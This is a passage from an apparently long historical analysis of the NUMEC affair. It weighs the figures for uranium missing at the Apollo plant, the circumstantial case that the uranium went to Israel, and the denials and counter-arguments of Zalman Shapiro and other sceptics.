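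It is unclear how much of this Israel would have managed without Frauenknecht. It had engines to copy and perhaps friends in French industry, so he most likely saved it time and trouble with the Atar. Israel paid him a dollar a document, a low price even for that. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency put the cost of the fifty embargoed jets at $200 million, a thousand times what he received.

### Records that could settle the matter

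The Swiss case file would probably show what Frauenknecht sold. Prosecutors who charge someone with passing on 200,000 documents normally have some inventory of them, and the full judgment should explain which losses the judges considered military. A list of Sulzer's microfilms would be a useful check, because Frauenknecht took drawings that the firm had already copied. It would show what had been in the crates, including any airframe drawings. The exchange of notes over Alon falls within 1967 to 1969, the period that volume 24 of Dodis' *Diplomatische Dokumente der Schweiz* covers. Swiss diplomatic papers could show what Bern knew about the attachés, but they are unlikely to explain how IAI built an aircraft.

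Dassault's production and shipping records for 1968 to 1971, and any contract with North American Rockwell, would settle the claim of French help. An American company would ordinarily have needed its government's permission to help make a foreign fighter, so the State Department may hold a copy of an application. If a thorough search of its files found none, the Rockwell story would be considerably weaker. IAI's production records would show when it began building the aircraft and where the early engines came from.

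Some of the evidence may be in the aircraft. Israel sold 39 refurbished Neshers to Argentina, which retired the last of them in 2015. Manufacturers stamp components with part numbers and inspection marks that often survive repainting and overhaul. French marks deep inside the structure of an early Nesher would be strong evidence that Dassault had supplied more than drawings, provided the part was original and not a replacement from an older Mirage.

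## How much uranium was missing at NUMEC

Frauenknecht told the Swiss judges roughly what he had taken, but nobody has a similar account of the uranium missing at Apollo, Pennsylvania. Published figures for the missing uranium-235 range from about 94 kilograms to 463. Most are compatible, but they measure different things, and writers about the case have sometimes compared the wrong ones.

### The company and its uranium

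Zalman Shapiro was a chemist who had helped develop the reactor of the first nuclear submarine, the USS Nautilus. He founded NUMEC in 1957 with money from Apollo Industries. Apollo's heads were Morton Chatkin, Ivan Novick, who later led the Zionist Organization of America, and David Lowenthal, who had helped resettle Holocaust survivors in Israel, according to Mattson. These ties, like Shapiro's own dealings with Israeli officials, are relevant to motive but do not affect the calculation of how much uranium was missing.

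The plant converted uranium hexafluoride, the form in which uranium leaves an enrichment plant, into oxides and carbides for reactor fuel. Its customers included the Navy's reactor programme, which used HEU. The plant also recovered uranium from its own scrap and other firms'. The government owned the uranium, and NUMEC held most of it under fixed-price contracts. Atlantic Richfield bought the company's assets in April 1967, according to EECAP's *Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation-Apollo Information*, and Babcock & Wilcox took over in 1971. Shapiro and his managers kept running the plant until the early 1970s.

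### A duty to pay

When the AEC wrote its licensing rules in 1955, it considered telling private firms how to count and guard nuclear material, but decided against it. According to the General Accounting Office (1967), Congress's auditor, the AEC reasoned that a prudent businessman would look after material that was valuable and that he had to pay for if he lost it. It also expected criminal penalties, up to death for some offences meant to benefit a foreign nation, to deter theft.

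Charging a firm for missing uranium gives it a good reason to prevent waste, since the GAO's figures value the uranium at about $12,000 per kilogram of U-235. But the charge is a poor safeguard against theft on behalf of a state, which might be willing to pay that price. The government's accounts balance once the firm has paid, regardless of where the uranium went.

The rules also left much to the firm's judgment. Hollingsworth, the AEC's general manager, told Congress in February 1966 that licensees had to report promptly any losses "other than normal operating losses". NUMEC generally recorded a loss only when it closed a contract, and then only the amount it had guessed when bidding. No one could therefore detect an abnormal loss from its books while the job was running.

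AEC inspectors had complained about the plant's records since 1960. In 1962 a headquarters team found that internal control was "extremely limited", but the commission's New York office objected that the team should have applied ordinary business standards. The GAO noted that no such standards existed for nuclear material. The AEC stopped relying mainly on the duty to pay for lost material in May 1966, after the loss at Apollo had come to light.

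### The survey of November 1965

Some uranium is lost at every step of processing. It settles as dust in filters, goes up exhaust stacks, washes into drains and clings to pipes and overalls. Shapiro told the Washington Star that this was like cooking a small thing in a large pot, where some of it sticks. Cochran and Tamplin (1977) attached the Star's report to their testimony before a House subcommittee, *Mr. Conran's Allegations*.

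An inspector calculates the total loss by taking the uranium the plant has received and subtracting what it has shipped and what is still there. The inspector then subtracts an estimate of how much went down drains, up stacks and so on. The AEC called the remaining, unexplained loss "material unaccounted for".

A team from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) counted the uranium at NUMEC's Apollo plant in the first twelve days of November 1965. The AEC's *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966) reports that NUMEC had received 14,693 kg of U-235 since 1957 and shipped 13,993 kg. That should have left 700 kg, but the team found 522 kg. The total loss was therefore 178 kg, or 1.2 percent of receipts, while NUMEC had reported a loss of only 149 kg.

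The team could explain just under half of the 178 kg:

| Route | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Liquid waste discharged | 58.0 |
| Exhaust stacks | 14.0 |
| Clothing, shoes and laundry | 5.0 |
| Vault fire, February 1963 | 3.0 |
| Soil at a waste burial pit | 2.2 |
| Waste stored in drums | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **84.2** |

That left 93.8 kg unexplained, or 0.64 percent of receipts.

Gilinsky (2013), in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, argues that the true unexplained loss was probably larger. He was a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. Since NUMEC and the AEC both wanted a small figure, he is sure they made generous allowances for ordinary losses. The motive is plausible, but the AEC's report is evidence against this. The waste liquid was usually cloudy, and NUMEC drew its samples from above the bottom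 of the tank, where solids would have settled. The team thought the plant might have discarded 15 kg more than the table shows, yet left that amount in the unexplained column, whereas officials who wanted to shrink the figure would have moved it.

There are better reasons to be cautious about the 178 kg figure. The team relied on NUMEC's own measurements for about 99 percent of the 522 kg in stock. It reweighed 146 of some 2,300 items and found six discrepancies it could not explain, a number its sampling plan allowed. The team also counted all the enriched uranium at Apollo, so some of the 178 kg was probably less enriched than HEU, although later writers usually describe all of it as HEU. The day after the team finished at the plant, NUMEC hired one of the principal AEC inspectors. The Justice Department saw no case for prosecution, and Shapiro said the company had simply been looking for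 good people.

### The rocket fuel contract

An unusually large share of the uranium appeared to be missing from one job. In September 1962 NUMEC agreed to make uranium carbide for Westinghouse's Astronuclear Laboratory, which was developing a nuclear rocket engine. NUMEC received 1,013 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to about 93 percent and delivered 713 kg as acceptable product. It could not find 61 kg of the U-235 it should have returned, or 6 percent of what it had received, which was five times the plant's average.

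NUMEC called the process "extremely dirty and dusty", and a Westinghouse official agreed that nobody had comparable experience with it. The company also suspected that it had buried uranium with its waste. According to the AEC's *Summary Notes of Meeting with Representatives*, Shapiro conceded at an August 1965 meeting that NUMEC had no record of how many drums came from this contract. Workers dug up two burial pits that autumn and eventually recovered only about seven kilograms. Supervisors had destroyed many of the production records that might have helped while cleaning up during a strike in early 1964. The AEC team described the destruction as inadvertent.

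The most convincing explanation for the 6 percent is that NUMEC mixed material from different contracts. It ran scrap from several customers through the recovery line without fully cleaning the line between jobs, then divided the recovered uranium among them by formula, assuming an average loss of 1.5 percent. When it later ran two large scrap jobs separately, it lost 4.1 percent on one and about 3 percent on the other. Earlier customers had therefore probably been credited with uranium that belonged to others, and the shortage ended up on the Westinghouse job because that contract was still open. The AEC team thought this highly probable. An unnamed source told the Star that Shapiro had knowingly covered each loss with material from the next batch, which Shapiro called "utterly ridiculous and totally untrue".

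Whichever version is right, mixing contracts explains only why the shortage on one contract looked so large. It does not reduce the 178 kg total, because that covers the whole plant.

NUMEC eventually paid $929,000 for 67 kg of uranium lost on a contract with Westinghouse, according to an NRC case history cited by Cochran and Tamplin. NUMEC did not admit wrongdoing by paying, because the contract made it liable for losses whatever the cause. The payment also did not cover the plant's total loss, although Shapiro said NUMEC had paid up to $1 million for losses in earlier years.

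### The later totals

The GAO found that the total loss had reached 260 kg out of 21,750 kg received by the end of 1966, again 1.2 percent. NUMEC had lost another 82 kg in fourteen months, which it attributed to the large quantities it was processing. AEC inspectors were in the plant for part of that time and everyone there knew that the commission was worried, so a thief would have had good reason to stop. The steady loss rate is therefore modest evidence that most of the loss came from processing, at least in 1966.

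Mattson cites an Energy Department history that puts the loss of HEU at 269 kg through 1968 and 76 kg afterwards, or 345 kg in all. The NRC's final accounting in 1982 started from a higher loss of 463 kg for HEU work from 1957 to 1978. Babcock & Wilcox recovered 95 kg of this when it dismantled the plant, and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the walls and floors. That leaves 337 kg unaccounted for, close to the Energy Department's total.

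In the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, Gilinsky says unexplained losses in the few years after 1965 were "even larger" than those in the 1965 inventory. The published totals do not support this. The loss grew by about 91 kg between the survey and the end of 1968, slightly less than the 93.8 kg already unexplained, and some of that additional uranium must have gone down the drains as before.

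### How many bombs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kg of U-235 in HEU as a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which inspectors can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacture.

| Figure | U-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained loss to October 1965 | 93.8 | 3.8 |
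| Total loss to October 1965 | 178 | 7.1 |
| Total loss through 1968 | 269 | 10.8 |
| Total to 1978, before recovery | 463 | 18.5 |
| Total after recovery and estimated residue | 337 | 13.5 |

Journalists converted the missing uranium into bombs at different rates. The New Zealand Press Association's *Enough For Six Bombs* equated 100 kg with six bombs in September 1966. In 1977 the Washington Star equated about 93 kg with nine small weapons in one article and with twenty in another. A skilled designer can build a bomb with less than 25 kg, so none of these numbers is absurd, but they reflect assumptions about the bomb more than knowledge of how much uranium was missing.

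The conversion also depends on the uranium being in a usable form. The 58 kg in liquid waste left the plant in small amounts over several years and could not realistically have been made into two bombs. Any low-enriched uranium in the total would have needed further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore upper limits on what a thief could have gained from each recorded loss.

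### Loss rates before and after 1968

Gilinsky's best statistical argument is that the losses fell sharply. He writes that they "exceeded 2 percent" of the HEU that the plant processed in the ten years through 1968 and were under 0.2 percent in the next ten. If the same kind of plant can lose a tenth as much, the early losses need a special explanation.

Gilinsky's 2 percent is higher than the GAO's 1.2 percent because he divided by HEU alone, while the GAO divided by all the U-235 the plant had received, including U-235 in low-enriched fuel for power reactors. If 269 kg was more than 2 percent, the plant must have processed less than about 13,450 kg of U-235 as HEU. At least 8,300 kg of the GAO's 21,750 kg would then have been in less enriched uranium, which is plausible for a plant that also made commercial fuel.

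The later rate is less certain. It appears to be based on the Energy Department's figure of 76 kg, which is hard to reconcile with the NRC's 463 kg unless somebody had already subtracted the uranium found in dismantling. If 269 kg of the 463 had gone by the end of 1968, the plant lost 194 kg in the following decade. Subtracting the 126 kg recovered or estimated to remain leaves 68 kg, close to the department's 76. But some of the recovered uranium may have been in the pipes since the early 1960s, in which case the subtraction makes the later losses look too small and the earlier ones too large.

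Without the subtraction, the later rate could be as high as about 0.5 percent. Crediting all 126 kg to the years before 1969, which is surely too generous to NUMEC, would lower the early rate to about 1.1 percent. Even then, the plant's HEU loss rate was at least twice as high in the first period as in the second, though the fall may have been much smaller than tenfold.

The break in the figures is also weak evidence of what caused the losses. The AEC had forced the company to tighten its procedures from 1966, and the dusty rocket fuel job had ended. Shapiro's team stayed into the 1970s, so the break does not coincide with a change of management. The problem also continued after they left. A New York Times article in Cochran and Tamplin's testimony reports that the company could not account for about 100 pounds (45 kg) of HEU in 1974.

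### The uranium found in dismantling

The investigative reporter Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* (1991) that the missing uranium, about 100 kg, was found when Babcock & Wilcox dismantled the plant. The 95 kg recovered is close to the 93.8 kg unexplained, and if they were the same uranium, little would remain in dispute.

Gilinsky replies that Hersh confused two quantities. The 93.8 kg was the unexplained loss up to October 1965, but the 95 kg was recovered from the plant after it had run for another thirteen years, so it has to be subtracted from the 463 kg lost over the whole period. Gilinsky is right, and his point refutes Hersh's claim as Hersh stated it. Nobody can tell which years the uranium in the pipes came from.

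Gilinsky says that the recovered uranium has no bearing on whether there was a diversion, and that the AEC may already have counted it among the normal losses. But the AEC's 1965 list of explained losses did not include uranium stuck in equipment or soaked into the building. Its report named both as possible causes of the unexplained loss. Any of the recovered 95 kg that was already there by 1965 therefore accounts for part of the 93.8 kg unexplained loss. The dismantling showed that the building could hold about as much uranium as the AEC had been unable to explain, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible but does not prove it.

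He also describes the remaining 337 kg as more than three times the amount unaccounted for in 1965. This seems to repeat the kind of mistake he found in Hersh. The Energy Department's 269 kg continues the series of total losses that includes 178 and 260 kg, and those totals count uranium discharged in waste. If the NRC's 463 kg does too, the 337 kg should be compared with 178 kg, and it is less than twice as large. Subtracting from the 337 kg the 84.2 kg that the AEC had explained by 1965 would leave about 250 kg. Even that probably overstates the unexplained loss, because the plant kept discharging waste after 1965.

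### What an inventory difference can prove

The figures prove that NUMEC lost track of a great deal of weapons-usable uranium. They cannot show where it went, because the books would have the same gap whether the uranium was stolen or ended up in the river. A steady measurement error of 0.64 percent on everything the plant received would have produced the whole unexplained loss of 1965, even with no uranium missing. The AEC team looked for such an error in the shipments to Westinghouse and found that the two firms' totals agreed to within 15 grams. Any large error was therefore more likely to be in the scrap and residues, which were much harder to sample.

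The inventory difference also does not set a firm limit on theft, because a plant with no difference might still have had uranium stolen. In early 1964, AEC inspectors found more uranium at Apollo than NUMEC had to account for under some of its scrap contracts. A surplus like that can hide a removal elsewhere, as can a drum of residue whose label overstates its uranium content.

The records also do not show when the uranium disappeared. Gilinsky points out that the AEC's figures show more HEU missing in 1963 than in any other year, but NUMEC recorded losses when it closed contracts, so the uranium may have disappeared in a different year. The GAO concluded that it could not establish even an approximate period for the unexplained part of the loss.

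Charles Keller, who had led the AEC's outside checks on the plant's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that he blamed sloppy operations, poor records and bad sampling for the missing uranium. He added that if he were planning to steal nuclear material, he would choose this kind of plant.

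## The case that NUMEC uranium went to Israel

Four men did the most to argue that the uranium missing at Apollo was stolen and sent to Israel: Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner; Roger Mattson, who had led an NRC staff task force; Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology; and John Hadden, who had been the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv.

None of them claimed to have seen a theft. Their case is circumstantial: Israel had a motive, the plant offered an opportunity, NUMEC's trade with Israel provided a way to ship the uranium, and the CIA reportedly found a trace of it in Israel. Gilinsky puts the conclusion in the "beyond-a-reasonable-doubt category", a stronger claim than the CIA has made in any paper it has released.

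### Motive

HEU offered Israel a shortcut to a bomb before Dimona produced plutonium. Gilinsky points to a second use. Adding some highly enriched "driver fuel" to a reactor raises its power and lets it make more plutonium. Israel could therefore have wanted HEU even if its designers had already settled on a plutonium bomb.

The CIA's *Possible Diversion of Weapons Grade Nuclear Materials to Israel* (1972), a heavily censored memorandum that Hadden probably wrote, raises the possibility that Shapiro and his associates already had a diversion in mind when they founded NUMEC in 1957. This is hard to believe, because France promised Israel a reactor and a separation plant that same year, and founding a company to make fuel for the US Navy was a slow and expensive way to steal uranium. The memorandum's other suggestion, that the idea came after the discovery of Dimona, is more plausible. From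 December 1960 Israel faced American pressure over the reactor, and a second source of bomb material would have made it less dependent on Dimona.

Hadden went further when he briefed government investigators in 1978. Mattson describes his handwritten notes for the briefing as an outline of a wider Israeli-American conspiracy to support the weapons programme. The notes show what Hadden believed, but they are not independent evidence that he was right.

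Motive makes Israel the obvious suspect if there was a theft. It does much less to show that there was one.

### Opportunity

According to the 1972 memorandum, NUMEC shipped several hundred kilograms of U-235 abroad under about 28 contracts between August 1958 and October 1965. The AEC compared the shipper's figures with the receiver's but did not independently confirm the amount in each shipment, so its check relied on at least one of them being honest.

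The memorandum also suggested how to move stolen uranium. A thief could divide it into lots of about twenty pounds, too small to start a chain reaction, and coat them in lead or nickel. The lots could then go by diplomatic pouch, on an Israeli merchant ship or with El Al, the Israeli airline. About eleven such packages would have held the whole unexplained loss of 1965.

Accounts differ on how easily someone could have taken the uranium out of the building. Duckett recalled that George Murphy, a congressional staff member who visited the plant, said he could have walked off with his pockets full of pellets. Keller, however, told the FBI that removing 50 kg would have taken "a great deal of collusion". According to Mattson, NRC staff concluded in 1980 that removal would have been relatively easy. Murphy and Keller could both be right if Murphy meant one visitor taking a few pellets and Keller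 meant a bulk removal. A large diversion would therefore have required either accomplices at the plant or many small thefts.

The CIA memorandum describes the period of January and February 1964 as "certainly the most suspect." Workers were on strike then, and the supervisors who destroyed production records had free access to the plant. The memorandum says that a fire in the uranium vault during the strike destroyed other records. But the AEC dated the fire to February 1963, so the memorandum seems to combine two separate events. The supervisors' destruction of records is still suspicious, though managers tidying up an idle plant could have done the same.

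### ISORAD and the food irradiators

NUMEC and Israel's atomic energy commission formed a joint company, ISORAD, to develop equipment for killing insects in fruit with radiation. Shapiro described it to the FBI in June 1966, after the AEC had asked whether he should have registered as the agent of a foreign government. He said he had discussed setting it up with the American ambassador to Israel and Joseph Eyal, the Israeli science attaché in Washington. The agents did not ask him about the missing uranium.

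Gilinsky finds ISORAD suspicious because its few Israeli directors included the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, who spent almost all his effort on weapons. NUMEC sent large shipments to Israel under ISORAD's name, and no government agency checked them. But a radiation business made sense in Israel because the country exported fruit, and its atomic energy commission was the natural partner. Shapiro's discussion with the ambassador also suggests he was not trying to hide the company, though a legitimate company can still provide cover for an illegal shipment.

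In November 1968 a confidential source gave the FBI a four-page document on how NUMEC packed its food irradiators. Mattson identifies the source as an employee. The source said "it would have been a simple matter" to hide large quantities of HEU in the machines and ship them to Israel.

The method makes technical sense. A food irradiator holds a strong radioactive source inside heavy shielding, which would give a customs officer good reason not to open it. The shielding would also block most of the weak radiation from HEU, and the machine is so heavy that the added weight would be hard to notice. But the person who described the method said only that it was possible, and did not claim to have seen anyone use it. Only irradiators shipped before November 1965 could have carried the uranium found missing in that year's survey, and Gilinsky does not date the ISORAD shipments.

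Gilinsky does date one other shipment, citing FBI interview reports that NUMEC delivered a 600-pound package to El Al in December 1963 and listed the contents as neutron sources. He connects this with the high losses recorded for 1963, but the connection is weak because the losses are dated only by when NUMEC closed its contracts. Neutron sources also travel in bulky shielding, so a package that really contained them could easily have weighed 600 pounds. This account is still more useful than the irradiator tip because investigators could have checked the airline's freight records for that month.

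### The visit of September 1968

On 6 September 1968, the AEC's New York security office reported that NUMEC wanted to receive four Israelis at Apollo on 10 September. The AEC approved the visit by telephone, and NUMEC's letters identifying the Israelis were dated 12 September, two days after the visit.

| Visitor | Declared position | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| Avraham Hermoni | Scientific counsellor, Israeli embassy | The same, and head of LAKAM's work in Washington |
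| Rafi Eitan | Chemist, Ministry of Defence | Senior Mossad operations officer on assignment to LAKAM |
| Avraham Bendor | Department of Electronics | Officer of Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, also assigned to LAKAM |
| Ephraim Biegun | Department of Electronics | Head of a technical department, in Shin Bet according to Mattson and in the Mossad according to Gilinsky |

Hermoni's declared post was genuine, but he had also been technical director of RAFAEL, Israel's weapons development authority, where, according to Gilinsky, he worked on the bomb. Eitan had led the team that captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, with Bendor in charge of logistics. Mattson also says Eitan organised Operation Plumbat, which took place shortly after his visit to Apollo. In the 1980s Eitan headed LAKAM and ran the spy Jonathan Pollard, and he later sat in Israel's parliament.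 Bendor, who changed his name to Shalom, became head of Shin Bet in 1981.

Gilinsky argues that Israel would not have sent such men to assess a power source, and that Bendor was well suited to working out how to move material off the site. He also thinks Shapiro must have known who they were. Shapiro's many Israeli contacts make that suspicion reasonable, but no released document confirms it.

NUMEC (1968) gave the AEC a different explanation, saying that the visitors had met Shapiro and four of the company's electric generator specialists to discuss plutonium-powered generators. These generators make electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238, an isotope unsuited to bombs, and can run for years without attention. Gilinsky notes that the Israelis supposedly wanted them for security fences around their water systems.

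Later records give this explanation some support. On 30 September Shapiro spoke to Hermoni and Biegun, who were both "anxious to move ahead" despite some problems. He also wrote to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, about the licensing rules for such generators, and in November Seaborg sent him the conditions for exporting them. A spy agency could well have wanted a power source for remote sensors, which would explain why Biegun came. Its officers would normally have hidden their employer even on legitimate business. Eitan's presence is harder to explain this way, and a real commercial project could also have been cover for something else.

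The visit came three years after the AEC had found the shortage, so it cannot have been reconnaissance for taking the uranium already missing. The four could have been preparing another theft, but the plant's total recorded loss grew by only about 9 kg between the end of 1966 and the end of 1968. If the totals for those dates are comparable, a large new diversion is unlikely. The visit is good evidence that Israeli intelligence officers dealt with NUMEC under false descriptions, and it makes earlier secret dealings more plausible, but it is not evidence that they removed uranium.

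### The man on the loading dock

The only person known to have described something like a diversion in progress spoke to the FBI on 21 March 1980. He had started work at Apollo in February 1965. He said that one evening in late March or early April of that year, he went out to the loading dock for some air and saw a flatbed truck.

According to the FBI record, the truck carried steel cabinets with gauges on the front and what looked like a lathe. Shapiro paced the dock while the shipping foreman and a NUMEC driver put "stove pipes" into the cabinets. The pipes held canisters of a kind the plant normally used for highly enriched uranium. The witness read on the shipping order that the load was going to Israel by ship. Somebody then snatched the clipboard from him, and an armed guard ordered him to leave. He said that the personnel manager threatened the next day to fire him if he talked, and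 that men from his union later gave him a similar warning.

Mattson's introduction to the documents says the man encountered "armed strangers" loading the truck. But in Mattson's longer summary of the interview, NUMEC's foreman and driver loaded it, with Shapiro and a single armed guard present. Armed strangers would suggest an outside operation, whereas employees loading a truck with the owner present could have been shipping an ordinary order.

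Parts of the scene fit an ordinary order. NUMEC legally sold equipment to Israel, and smuggled uranium would not be expected to come with a paper naming its true destination. The canisters are harder to explain because they usually held HEU. But the man did not claim to have looked inside them, and he had been at the plant for only about two months. They could have held something else that night.

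He was also recalling one evening fifteen years earlier. Babcock & Wilcox had fired him in October 1978 for abandoning his job after an illness that he blamed on the work, and he was still in dispute with the company when he spoke to the FBI. He said he had kept quiet because he had a large family to support. That explanation is believable, but it does not make his memory more reliable. His grievance was with the plant's later owner, so a story about Shapiro would have been an indirect way to take revenge. The FBI could have tested his account by questioning the foreman and the driver. According to Mattson, the reason the bureau dropped the matter is unknown.

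The date is another problem. The AEC had begun to uncover the shortage in early 1965, so a loading in late March or April may have come too late to explain what the inspectors had already found. It could have added to the total in the November survey, but removing more uranium that spring would have been reckless. Other former employees told the FBI about trucks that took shipments from NUMEC straight to Israeli vessels near New York, but such deliveries were to be expected from a company that traded openly with Israel.

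The package Gilinsky found suspicious left in December 1963, the CIA memorandum gives early 1964 as the more likely date, and the witness remembered spring 1965. A diversion spread over several years could include all three, but none confirms another.

### What Shapiro did

The records show that Shapiro worked closely with Israel for years. He had advised its atomic energy programme by 1960 and later let an Israeli scientist work at NUMEC for at least nine months. On 3 November 1968 ten men met Hermoni at Shapiro's house. Shapiro told AEC officials the next year that the group had discussed how to help Israel with some technical problems. He had also met Jeruham Kafkafi, Hermoni's subordinate, about half a dozen times. The officials wrote that he stayed calm until they pressed him about a meeting with Kafkafi at Pittsburgh airport.

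Shapiro's accounts of these contacts are open to question. He told the AEC that the Israelis had never asked him for classified information, according to a letter from the FBI (1969) to the CIA. In 1977 he told FBI agents that he had never knowingly been in contact with foreign intelligence officers. The Tribune-Review's *Many details of NUMEC's Israel dealings still shrouded in secrecy* reports that he admitted to a congressional committee in 1978 that he knew Meir Amit, a former Israeli intelligence chief, but denied knowing any others. Henry Myers, an aide to the committee's chairman, Morris Udall, called the denial "probably a lie". Shapiro may not have known what some of his visitors really did, since several gave false positions. If he was hiding something, it was not necessarily stolen uranium, since he could have lost his security clearance merely for helping a foreign government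 too freely.

In January 1969 the FBI's Pittsburgh office reported that Shapiro had said he would fight for Israel and that Jewish organisations regarded him highly. A later FBI summary mentioned his fund-raising for Israel. Many law-abiding Americans gave Israel money and felt strongly about its survival, so none of this makes it more likely that Shapiro gave the country uranium. The Pittsburgh office admitted that the people it had interviewed "produced no concrete information" about a diversion.

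FBI wiretaps recorded Shapiro discussing business ventures in Israel and a possible move there. The released summaries mention no conversation about removing uranium, but the surveillance began three years after the loss and might have missed anything earlier. Shapiro denied any part in a diversion and was never charged before his death in 2016, aged 96. The local Valley News Dispatch notes that decades of inquiries ended without an indictment.

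### What the CIA concluded

American officials described the intelligence on the case with varying confidence.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Henry Kissinger, in a memorandum to President Nixon | "circumstantial evidence" that Israel illegally obtained US material by about 1965 |
| March 1972 | CIA memorandum, probably by Hadden | "a distinct possibility" |
| February 1976 | Duckett to the NRC, as interviewers summarised his account in 1978 | "very clear circumstantial evidence" |
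| April 1977 | Anthony Lapham, the CIA's general counsel | the claim of no evidence is "difficult to square with our intelligence information" |
| August 1977 | Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA operations official, to congressional staff | no facts "which would stand up in court" |
| February 1978 | CIA officials to the NRC | "no hard evidence", but a diversion was "a likely possibility" |

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Shackley explained that the CIA wanted to improve an intelligence estimate, while the FBI needed material for a criminal case. An analyst can think a theft likely without having any evidence to present in court. The 1972 wording is also more cautious than it sounds in isolation. The memorandum said that officials "must" assume the possibility for the sake of national security, which is advice about what risk to guard against rather than an estimate of its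 likelihood.

Duckett's briefing was the most forceful statement of the case, but the two commissioners who recalled it in most detail were unconvinced. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978) recorded their memories two years later. Edward Mason, an engineer, thought Duckett had a "flimsy case" and was "stretching". Gilinsky remembered Duckett saying he believed a diversion had taken place. Gilinsky was "not entirely persuaded", but he was impressed that a senior CIA official had reached that conclusion.

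In 1978, Gilinsky did not recall Duckett saying whether Israel's bombs contained highly enriched uranium. He later became much more certain. He and Mattson wrote in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that Duckett had startled the NRC with the CIA's conclusion that the missing uranium was in Israeli bombs. The earlier account deserves more weight as a record of the briefing. Gilinsky's change of mind must owe much to what he learned afterwards, including who the four visitors were.

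Some of Duckett's arguments were weak. He told the NRC's interviewers that the missing uranium could not all be stuck in the pipes, because it would have started a chain reaction. But the 95 kg later recovered during dismantling had evidently been spread thinly enough to avoid this. He also mentioned Israeli practice with A-4 attack aircraft, which he thought made sense only as training to drop a nuclear bomb. By 1967 Israel had plutonium for such a bomb, so the training is not evidence that it had HEU, let alone HEU from NUMEC.

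The CIA also knew little about the plant at first hand. Duckett (1976), in *Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC)*, told the agency's director that its files on the case came mostly from the AEC and the FBI, and included none of the AEC's investigative reports. The CIA's *The NUMEC Case*, Shackley's record of an August 1977 meeting, confirms that the agency had no record of conducting its own investigation in the United States. The CIA's opinion therefore adds little to the other agencies' evidence about what happened at Apollo. Its value depends on what the CIA had learned in Israel, most of which censors have removed from the released papers.

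An outline for the February 1978 briefing refers to a "process of deductive reasoning to find out how uranium obtained", then lists NUMEC, Shapiro and "centrifuge", a machine for enriching uranium. The CIA had apparently started from the belief that Israel had enriched uranium and worked backwards to possible sources. NUMEC was a sensible candidate because it had lost a great deal of HEU and had close ties to Israel, but the argument depends on that initial belief being correct.

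The CIA's grounds for that belief reportedly included a sample its agents collected near Dimona in 1968. Gilinsky and Mattson quote John Marcum, a White House staff member who found the agency's case "persuasive, though not conclusive" after speaking to Shackley in July 1977. Marcum had heard details that remain secret. Without the sample, the public evidence is consistent with a theft, but almost as consistent with a badly run company that had lawful business with Israel and some visitors who lied about their jobs.

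## The case against a diversion, and the uranium sample on which the sides part

Sceptics of the diversion theory argue that the Apollo plant was so dirty and badly run that it could have lost the missing uranium without any theft, and that the government looked for a thief and did not find one. Shapiro made this argument himself, and several officials who knew the plant or the files agreed with him. The sceptics have the most difficulty explaining the enriched uranium that the CIA reportedly detected near Dimona. It could come close to proving that somebody stole American uranium, but only if its enrichment was 97.7 percent, and the official records usually cited for the sample do not include that figure.

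### Shapiro's denials

Two FBI agents interviewed Shapiro in Pittsburgh on 27 June 1977 and spent the first hour discussing a waiver of rights they wanted him to sign. According to Mattson, Shapiro told them that to his knowledge nobody had ever diverted enriched uranium from NUMEC. He called the chances of anyone succeeding minuscule and emphatically denied any part in a diversion.

Congressman Udall questioned Shapiro at much greater length on 21 December 1978. The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs (1978) kept a transcript, *Informal Meeting Between Interior Committee Representatives and Dr. Zalman M. Shapiro*. Shapiro was not under oath, had three lawyers with him and could decline any question. He said, "I never diverted any material to anybody." He blamed the rumours on opponents of nuclear power, who wanted to show that it invited theft, and on people who wanted to embarrass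 Israel. That may explain some of the newspaper stories of the 1970s, but the CIA had secretly suspected him since 1968.

Some of his answers weaken the case against him. He was positive that no Israeli money had gone into NUMEC. About 25 private investors had put up roughly $250,000, and a Pittsburgh bank had lent a similar sum against the equipment. The Israeli scientist whose stay had interested the CIA, a metallurgist named Bernard Cinai, worked for about a year on fuel that mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, with the AEC's permission. NUMEC also employed Argentine and Japanese specialists. ISORAD's irradiators generally used radioactive cobalt, which has no use as a bomb material.

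Shapiro also said that NUMEC had never shipped enriched uranium or plutonium to Israel, except perhaps a little inside a neutron source. Gilinsky and Mattson write that the company regularly made "sizeable nuclear shipments" to Israel. Both statements can be true if those shipments were radiation sources and equipment, in which case the dispute is over what else the crates contained.

He described the plant as hard to rob. Guards were on duty around the clock, custodians controlled the vaults, and employees worked in each other's sight. Foreign shipments left in sealed containers, and a customer who received the wrong weight or enrichment would have complained. Relying on customers to complain works well against cheating an ordinary customer, but it would not have worked if the customer wanted the extra uranium, or if a thief had hidden it in a machine that nobody expected to contain any.

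Udall also quoted an AEC security director who concluded in 1973 that NUMEC's procedures were not designed to stop an employee from removing nuclear material. Shapiro replied that this referred to the years after he left, and that earlier inspectors had found security adequate.

His answers about Israeli visitors are less satisfactory. He did not recall Hermoni ever coming to Apollo, although NUMEC had told the AEC that Hermoni visited in September 1968. He also could not remember Ephraim Lahav, a former scientific counsellor at the Israeli embassy, when asked about him. Later in the same session he gave Lahav's name for the man he had met at Pittsburgh airport in June 1969, whom the AEC's record identifies as Kafkafi. This could be honest confusion, since nine years had passed and Udall had just mentioned Lahav.

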